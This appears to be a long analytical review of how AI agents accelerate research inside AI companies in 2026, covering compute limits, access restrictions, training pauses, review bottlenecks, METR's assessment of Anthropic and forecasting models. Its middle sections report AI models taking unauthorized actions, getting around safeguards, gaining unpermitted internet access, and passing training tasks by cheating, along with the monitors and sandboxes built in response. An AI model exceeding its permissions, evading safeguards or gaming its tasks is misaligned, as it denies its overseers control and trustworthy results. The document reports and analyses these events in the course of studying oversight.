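Agents now compete with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding agents and similar tools grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI doesn't give the share, but it must have started at 1% or less to grow that much. The company adds that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

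By mid-August, according to the Free Press Journal, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record that month. So the agents had not yet crowded out experiments, although a growing supply of chips may have hidden competition between the two for computing power.

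In mid-September, Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on the share of companies' research budgets that goes to running agents. The same month, Anthropic began reporting how it allocates its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### What money can buy

The number of experiments a company can run at once depends mostly on its budget, and budgets are growing fast. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

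Even researchers with enough money can't always get chips immediately, however. The Hindustan Times reports that the price of renting Nvidia H100 chips on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, and that suppliers now demand multi-year contracts. New data centres take years to build, so the supply of computing power is almost a fixed limit for a project that has to finish next spring.

Bigger budgets also don't guarantee more experiments at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the total computing capacity of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends continued, the number of frontier-sized runs the world's AI chips could support would shrink by roughly a sixth to a third each year. Data on training runs since 2024 are scarce, so growth in training compute may already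 have slowed.

The physical part of the limit is the length of a run multiplied by the number of rounds that must happen in sequence. Even this part can shrink. If the code ran twice as fast and better judgment cut the rounds from ten to seven, the 30-day project would take 10.5 days. An agent that thinks instantly would still have to wait those 10.5 days, however many chips it had, so this wait is a lasting barrier. An even better researcher might need only four rounds, but if the second experiment depends on an unpredictable result from the first, the project needs at least two.

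## What do company rules and access restrictions hold back?

An agent can start a run only if somebody has allowed it to. Inside an AI company, agents work with the accounts, chips and files that the company gives them. A model may have the skill for a piece of research but be unable to do it without one of these.

### Skill without permission

The table shows what would happen to the project on document order if the company withheld each thing an agent needs.

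| The agent needs | Without it |
|---|---|
| Credentials (passwords and access keys) | It can write the training script but can't log in to the cluster, so a person has to run the script and paste back the errors |
| A quota of GPU time | It tests ten orderings one after another instead of all at once |
| Private code and data | It uses a public training program, and its result may not hold for the company's own |
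| Records of past experiments | It may repeat an ordering that a colleague tried last year |
| The right to launch costly runs | A good result on a small model stays untested on a large one until a person starts the run |
| Someone to approve its changes | The finished code waits, and so does all the work that depends on it |

Agents did much worse with fewer GPUs in Meta's tests of AIRA2, and models ranked experiments less accurately without past records in the study by Wang and colleagues. Even with access to a project's files, AI would still lack some knowledge that exists only in people's heads.

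An approval rule slows a project proportionally more when its experiments are short, which is also where agents are strongest. Suppose a person has to approve each of the project's ten rounds and takes four hours to answer each time. With three-day runs, the project takes 31.7 days instead of 30. On the small model, where a round takes 43 minutes, the project takes 47 hours instead of seven. A company could avoid most of the delay by approving a budget of GPU-hours once instead of approving every run.

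Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track the permissions they give AI systems and how much they use AI in high-stakes decisions. Without such records, outsiders mostly learn that agents had a permission when a company takes it away, as happened several times in 2026.

### OpenAI stops and restarts

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not tested for, and the company paused access. It then wrote new tests based on these failures and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that checks the whole session, not just single actions, and can pause it for the user to review. OpenAI had restored limited access several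 weeks before it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on July 20, and by then had seen no serious new case of the model getting around its safeguards.

The paused model was already useful for machine learning research. It had found a better way to lower the learning rate in the NanoGPT contest, and six later record entries cite its work. One is the 2,930-step entry that Claude Opus 4.7 produced in Prime Intellect's May experiment. Another, at 2,990 steps, is apparently the "human baseline" in that experiment, so the comparison between people and agents did not fully separate human work from AI work.

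OpenAI's next restrictions affected far more work. On July 20, after a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI shut down the service that runs code during training, then restored it with many new limits. It also stopped using frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment stopped for two weeks. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On August 18, many jobs involving its Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority.

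On August 7, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the reinforcement learning jobs it analysed, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total allocation, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction therefore held back work on Astra-class models much more than it held back experiments in general, although we can't tell from GPU time whether the replacement experiments were as valuable.

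The September pause followed another incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally with tools. Eleven days later, on October 1, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The models came back with fewer permissions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes an "offline world" for training and testing, where agents can use a browser that shows only saved web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI did not describe those safeguards. OpenAI considers the live internet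 unnecessary for training and most testing. That seems plausible, but an agent there can't read a paper from last week unless somebody has saved it.

Other controls remain after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. On a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17% less computing for the work itself. The two-week and 11-day pauses together took up about 7% of a year, though some jobs stopped for longer. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should also have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

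### Anthropic runs short of reviewers

Anthropic's restrictions began before its security incidents became public. The company trains its models in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks paired with programs that score them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automatic checks flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case.

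In April, Anthropic froze all changes to the environments in its main training runs for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them and required a new certificate for every repaired environment. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of the environments, such as tasks that were broken or that a model could pass by cheating. Some human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

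A security effort that also began in April took people away from research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. The company also cut the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data, and set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

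After the incidents became known in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated systems in which agents run. By August 31 most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed human review and others needed an improved automatic monitor. Anthropic reported in a September follow-up that it was still repairing and removing environments that encourage bad behaviour. It has apparently not announced that all the paused environments are running again.

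| Restriction | Began | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of the long-horizon model | Before July | Limited access restored by July 20 |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models | Summer | Pause ended after two weeks, with stricter controls |
| OpenAI: training and internal tool use of its most capable models | September | Resumed October 1, with training offline |
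| Anthropic: changes to training environments | April | Freeze ended after about a month |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Summer | Most running by August 31, some still paused |

### Twice the code, but not twice the review

Human review can become a bottleneck even when a company removes most other limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that did not cap its developers' use of commercial AI coding tools. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

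| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. This increase doesn't isolate AI's contribution, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The study's main estimate of the gain associated with AI use is a factor of 1.46.

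The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mainly through automatic review and approvals without comment. Based on the shares in the table, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold, little more than the number of reviewers. If the company had required such comments on 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more of them than they did, the total could have grown only about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

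The lighter review seems to have done little visible harm. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and developers did not undo a larger share of changes. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. But these figures don't measure security holes, code that is hard to maintain, or unnoticed faults. Unnoticed faults matter more in research, where a wrong result can look plausible, so a research team would take a bigger risk by relaxing review as much as this company did.

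Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined review in more than 2,000 code repositories from 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, though weighting the results by contributor removes that gap. For people running many agents, the rate fell below 30%. Their work already received less review in early 2024, at about 50%, so the agents explain only part of the difference.

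### Do better agents earn more access?

There are good reasons to expect companies to loosen their rules. Most of the pauses in the table ended within weeks, and companies can reuse a monitoring system built for one model on the next. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that agents also leave detailed logs and that a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. If agents take over routine work, people have more time for review. OpenAI used its own agents to search for weaknesses in its defences before it resumed training in October, so better models can speed up the safety work needed to end a pause.

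Competition pushes in the same direction. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training environments of its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists market pressure among the influences on how long such efforts last. It also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argues that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. On her view, faster safety work would shorten a pause.

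However, agents need access to do research, and that same access makes their mistakes dangerous. More skilled agents are both more useful and more dangerous. The clearest example is from August 7, when new evidence about Astra's abilities was enough for OpenAI to tighten its restrictions on the model. Anthropic's security team acted partly because it thought Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-equipped attackers. A company that fears theft has reason to give every account, human or automated, less access.

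Monitoring may not keep up either. Anthropic wrote in September that improving it becomes harder as models advance. A long series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a result nobody would approve. Chan, Padarath and colleagues write that automated research could produce more work than people can check, in forms they find harder to understand, while researchers lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors.

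Outside checks can also add delays. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but resumed training before they had verified the fixes. A law could require OpenAI to wait for that verification. Governments could also require a minimum level of human involvement in AI research, which companies could not then drop when it became inconvenient.

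Based on the 2026 record, long, complete stops seem less likely than permanent controls that tighten with each new model. Stops are expensive, and companies can move their chips to models that the rules don't cover. If a company restricts only its newest model, agents lose at most the difference between that model and the best one they may still use. While models improve quickly, this sets agents back a fairly short time, but the delay would grow if each new model took longer than the last to get approved.

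### Research from outside

Researchers at universities and non-profits usually have to wait until a company releases a model to use it. If the company's staff can use a model three months before its release, and the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every four months, staff have agents that can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. The gap can remain after release because companies may limit what the public version can do, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

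Differences in budget widen the gap between company researchers and outsiders. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, or over $150,000 in a year of 250 working days. At that rate, the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed for a six-day project would last less than five days. At the rate of the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers, it would last less than half a day. Outsiders also lack the companies' private code and records of failed experiments.

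Outsiders have some freedoms that insiders lack. OpenAI's offline rule covers the systems where it trains and tests frontier models, but not customers' use of released ones. A university group can therefore give a released model a live browser and let it start runs without asking a security team. For small experiments, this freedom may partly make up for having an older model.

The gap also affects what outsiders can know about the barriers. Most independent tests of research agents use released models and modest budgets, so they may underestimate what company staff can do with a newer model, private records and thousands of GPUs. But a test in which an agent has every permission it needs may overestimate what the same model can do inside a company that restricts it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost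 entirely behind closed doors", and even METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic, could not publish much of its evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that companies report confidentially to governments, with figures on matters such as how they divide their computing power and their use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Governments could then publish industry-wide totals without revealing any one company's secrets.

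## How much has AI sped up research inside AI companies, and what limits it there?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most detailed outside study of how AI affects the pace of research at an AI company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. It also saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year. The public can see only part of the evidence for either conclusion.

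### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews, which left out the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

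METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could tell readers that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but he argued in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

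METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. During the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

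### Two years of progress in one

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's models improved about 1.9 times as fast on this scale after October 2025 as before.

| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
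| Anthropic's earlier figure, in the technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR's overall judgment is that progress is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The figure for all developers is a reason to take the lower end seriously. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap between that figure and Anthropic's: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also notes that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 20% higher, the 1.9 would drop to about 1.6.

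The acceleration could also have been a single jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Claude Mythos Preview did so well partly because it was larger than earlier Claude models, in which case growth might slow again. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could still fit this explanation (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors). But including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, which counts against it.

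METR is also confident that training compute did not start growing faster. But three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and a few months of new models are not enough to establish that the faster pace will last.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and says other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI's speedup is 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If progress is instead 1.3 or 3 times as fast, the ends of METR's range, AI's speedup is about 1.2 or 2.1. These figures leave out any help from AI during the earlier period.

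### Anthropic's own estimates

The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had less confidence in its August judgment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer captured further gains.

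In September, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. Company statements from August and September that stop short of a sustained doubling came before METR's result, and the newest model in METR's data finished training only in September or October.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its November filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*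 (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already done so, although it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

### How much faster are the researchers?

If models improve twice as fast, the researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra reasons that progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better methods have to account for the whole acceleration. If compute used to supply a share c of the progress, then methods must now improve

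(2 − c) / (1 − c)

times as fast to double the total. That is 2.5 times if compute supplied a third of the earlier progress, and 3 times if it supplied half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as thinking. Cotra assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. If compute stays fixed, labour then has to grow by the square of the speedup, so making research 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace requires ever more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the current increase in labour is tenfold, which she calls very uncertain.

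This reasoning can be used to test how much experiment compute limits research. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort on a fixed number of chips. If AI had made methods improve 2.5 times as fast on the same chips, the elasticity would have to be higher than 0.5.

However, the evidence is too weak to rule it out. Counting only the 80% that METR credits to AI, methods improve about 1.9 to 2.1 times as fast as they would without AI, which is around the limit. The number of chips wasn't fixed either, since Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. METR's public finding covers training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether compute for experiments started growing faster.

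### Twelve times as productive, by their own account

Anthropic's employees have reported rapidly growing benefits from AI.

| Date | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Survey of 132 staff, with 53 interviews | Staff could fully hand over up to 20% of their work |
| April 2026 | Staff estimates for Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as productive |
| Mid-2026 | Staff estimates for Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 times |
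| October 2026 | Slack polls about the best internal model | About 12 times |

The first row comes from Shibu (2025), in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, and the last two from The Indian Express. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what the April figure would have to mean. On one reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose it all and have each member of its technical staff get four hours of work done in every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

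The twelvefold figure is close to Cotra's tenfold guess, but the match only weakly supports either. Infobae reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI lets an engineer finish 12 small tools in the time that one used to take, 11 of them may be tools that nobody would have built otherwise. Anthropic admits a similar problem with code volume, which rose eightfold per engineer there.

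METR had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May 2026, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that deals with automated research (METR, 2026). It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR also cited its own research on how badly people judge AI's effect on their work. In its 2025 trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

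Bad surveys can also hide an acceleration. In the same review, METR objected that Anthropic's argument did not consider whether AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. Six months later, METR reported roughly that.

### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that agents handle themselves. Anthropic reported in September that the share Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the index may reflect their mistakes about what counts as leading.

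Even if the ratings are right, this share alone can't explain a doubling. Suppose the work that Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none. By Amdahl's law, the researchers would work at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. A doubling would also require faster work on the other 74%, which people still lead.

Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but that researchers saw "signs of life". So even if an agent leads a quarter of the work, it may not lead the part that matters most for the next model.

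OpenAI's data from September also show that people often intervene. The company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It uses that term for a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

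That allows a rough comparison with METR's time horizon. If the hours refer to skilled human time, agents completed fewer than half of these tasks without help, whatever the overall success rate. Their 50% horizon for unaided work at OpenAI would then be below eight hours, compared with the 16 hours or more that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview on tidier tasks. The true difference could be smaller, because people sometimes step in when an agent would have managed alone.

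Ramez Naam, a technology writer who disputes extrapolations from METR's chart, saw no clear improvement in OpenAI's record on real research tasks in September. Anthropic's index rose steeply over roughly the same period. Both could be accurate, since an agent can increase its share of the work by taking over many more short jobs without getting better at long ones.

Naam's September reading and METR's later assessment don't directly contradict each other, because METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks, while Naam looked at how well OpenAI's agents did the research. A company's models can improve faster because people use agents for thousands of small jobs, even while those agents keep failing at larger ones.

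### No bottleneck in sight for a year

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this.

This claim is weaker than saying that nothing slows the research down. A team that waits three days for every run can still make steady progress, so experiment time could be a lasting barrier even if METR is right. A laboratory that can't buy chips as fast as Anthropic does may also run out of experiment compute much sooner.

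The finding also provides little evidence about judgment, human review or company rules, which are not among the four possible bottlenecks that METR lists. The past year gives some evidence about rules, because Anthropic's index rose almost twice as fast as before even though the company froze or paused some of its training environments. The index might have risen faster without the freezes and pauses, but they did not prevent a large acceleration.

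The bottleneck finding is particularly hard to weigh because Anthropic redacted details of the bottlenecks and of its forecasts. As a result, readers can't see why METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. METR's staff also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones wrote that the assessment "is missing too much". Outsiders are therefore relying mainly on the judgment of a small team that saw far more than they did, and that judgment deserves more weight than a forecast made from public data.

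McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic would publish an analysis in the coming weeks, including how the company measures up to its safety policy. If the analysis shows how quickly the compute used for experiments has grown, it would help outsiders check whether AI or extra chips drove the improvement in methods.

The finding is also weakened by the choice of benchmark, because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, which are also the ones companies can most easily train their models on. Scores on these tasks may keep rising unhindered for another year while progress on open-ended research is much slower. Forecasting AI Futures adds that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks than for Epoch AI's independent tests. However, METR notes that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and METR does not know how the acceleration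 carries over to broader, less well-defined tasks.

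## Which barriers do forecasters expect to fall first?

METR's finding of no major bottleneck covers only the next 12 months. Most longer-term forecasts put the barriers in a similar order, with coding falling first, experiment design next, and the choice of problems and the computing power for experiments last. They differ mainly on how long the later steps will take. The forecasts now old enough to check were mostly right about the order, but several underestimated how quickly agents would learn to code.

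### What researchers expected in 2024

All eight researchers in Owen's 2024 interviews expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging, with people still forming hypotheses and analysing results. They disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought that by 2029 agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their work. Four expected better assistants that would take over few tasks completely. The other two expected little help with research, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% "pretty optimistic".

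The two optimists were right about small experiments, but about three years early. Claude Opus 4.8 already carries out such experiments as the Coder in TasteVal. The 50% limit looks too low, at least at Anthropic, where METR's figures imply that models improve about 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as they would without it.

The pessimists doubted that coding agents would help much even if they worked, so they may not have expected weaker models than the others did. One pessimist thought an agent that could carry out a well-defined experiment would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", and believed that people need to write new code themselves to understand what later goes wrong. Another researcher thought such an agent would automate work that took up 60% of their time.

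The five people Forethought interviewed in 2024 estimated, with great uncertainty, that 900 times as much thinking labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

The low end of this range, a twofold speedup from 900 times the labour, implies an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of about 0.5, if progress speeds up in line with research effort and the two inputs have equal weight. The high end, a 20-fold speedup, implies about 0.93. Both values are below 1, so labour and compute are complements even under the most optimistic estimate. The low end already looks too low, because Anthropic's models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before while people still lead most of the research.

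The five interviewees disagreed most about choosing experiments. One argued that good researchers already do this well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could be. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that found more of them could gain a lot. TasteVal partly supports the second view, since Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best human experts. But that result covers only small experiments, where the interviewees expected AI to help most because most of the work is writing code.

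### A forecast about month-long projects

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events in general. They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

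The survey measured progress in effective compute, which combines extra computing power with better methods. If a new model uses twice the compute, and its methods need half as much compute as older methods for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration means effective compute grows as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Condition | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
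|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than people on open-ended research projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

METR concluded that AI success on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters, almost entirely by changing the superforecasters' minds, since the experts' median hardly moved. Beating people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would change little for either group, because many participants already expected AI to do that by 2027. Both groups thought post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up, and neither expected much faster growth in physical computing power. METR treats all of these findings as only suggestive because there were so few participants.

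The forecast is still open, because the last two-year period that could count starts at the beginning of 2027. Progress would have to average three times the old pace over that period. Anthropic's current doubling is not directly comparable, because METR measured it on benchmarks and against a later baseline (March 2024 to October 2025).

The table compares the limits that people named in these three studies with the evidence up to November 2026.

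| Limit | Who raised it | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable work | 4 of Owen's 8 | Weakened for coding | Agents handled most of the engineering in the shadow evaluations |
| Reasoning over long contexts | 3 of 8 | Weakened | Agents ported Bun, but still struggle with hard questions about long texts |
| Open-ended planning | 4 of 8 | Partly weakened | Agents choose small experiments well, but experts rejected their whole papers |
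| Novel ideas | 2 of 8 | No clear change | TasteVal produced no inventions, from models or people |
| Deep reasoning about a whole system | 2 of 8 | Not measured | No test separates it from other skills |
| Researchers' need to know their own code | 2 of 8 | Not measured | Nobody has compared teams that do and don't write it |
| Computing power used by the agents | 3 of 8 | Unclear | Companies publish too little about how they divide their chips |
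| Run time of experiments | Most of Forethought's 5 | Not weakened for the largest runs | The longest training runs have grown longer |
| Small results that fail in large models | Forethought's interviewees | Not measured for agents | TasteVal uses a single GPU |
| Month-long open-ended projects | METR's pilot | Not weakened enough | Agents failed on two six-day projects |

Owen's interviewees seem to have had a good sense of which limits would last. Half of those who raised reliability or planning expected it to improve substantially within five years, as did one of the three who raised long contexts. Nobody who raised deep reasoning or novelty expected that much improvement. But three of the five years remain, and deep reasoning and novelty are also among the hardest limits to measure.

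### Coding first, then taste

The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues released in December 2025, simulates a similar order. In the model, AI automates coding first. Computing power then limits how many experiments a company can run. Better research taste eases that limit, so the pace after coding is automated depends heavily on how quickly AI's taste improves. The model also assumes that new ideas get harder to find.

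Better taste can start a loop in which AI chooses better experiments, the results lead to a more capable AI, and that AI has even better taste. The model's creators call it a taste-only singularity if improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the last.

Before TasteVal, forecasters had to set the speed of this loop by judgment. In his settings of August 16, 2026, Kokotajlo assumed that taste doubles with roughly every 8 points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On TasteVal, Sherburn measured a doubling every 4.6 points since December 2025 and every 15.7 points before that. A model that scores 10 points higher than its predecessor would have 2.4 times the predecessor's taste at Kokotajlo's rate and 4.5 times at Sherburn's recent rate.

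Sherburn then ran 10,000 simulations with the new rate and left the other settings alone.

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's recent trend |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than the best people at almost any intellectual task. Changing just one number moves the median from mid-2030 to late 2028.

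Sherburn calls the results "naive extrapolations". The number of points per doubling is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 8.8, so the data do not rule out Kokotajlo's original 8. The simulation also extends the recent trend, which covers less than a year, to the end of the forecast.

The simulation also assumes that skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing which problem to work on, improve at the same rate as the skills it does measure. If taste depends equally on choosing experiments and choosing problems, and skill at choosing problems still doubles only every 15.7 points, overall taste would double about every 7.1 points. That is close to Kokotajlo's setting, so most of the shift in the forecast would probably disappear.

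TasteVal's tasks are messier than those in most tests of AI research. Sherburn gives them an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, about twice the average for METR's own 2025 tasks. But they lack some of the features that matter most in frontier research, such as live coordination with other agents.

### Forecasts with a slower finish

In February 2026, METR published a model by Thomas Kwa that predicts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It predates TasteVal and METR's work at Anthropic, so it does not include results from either.

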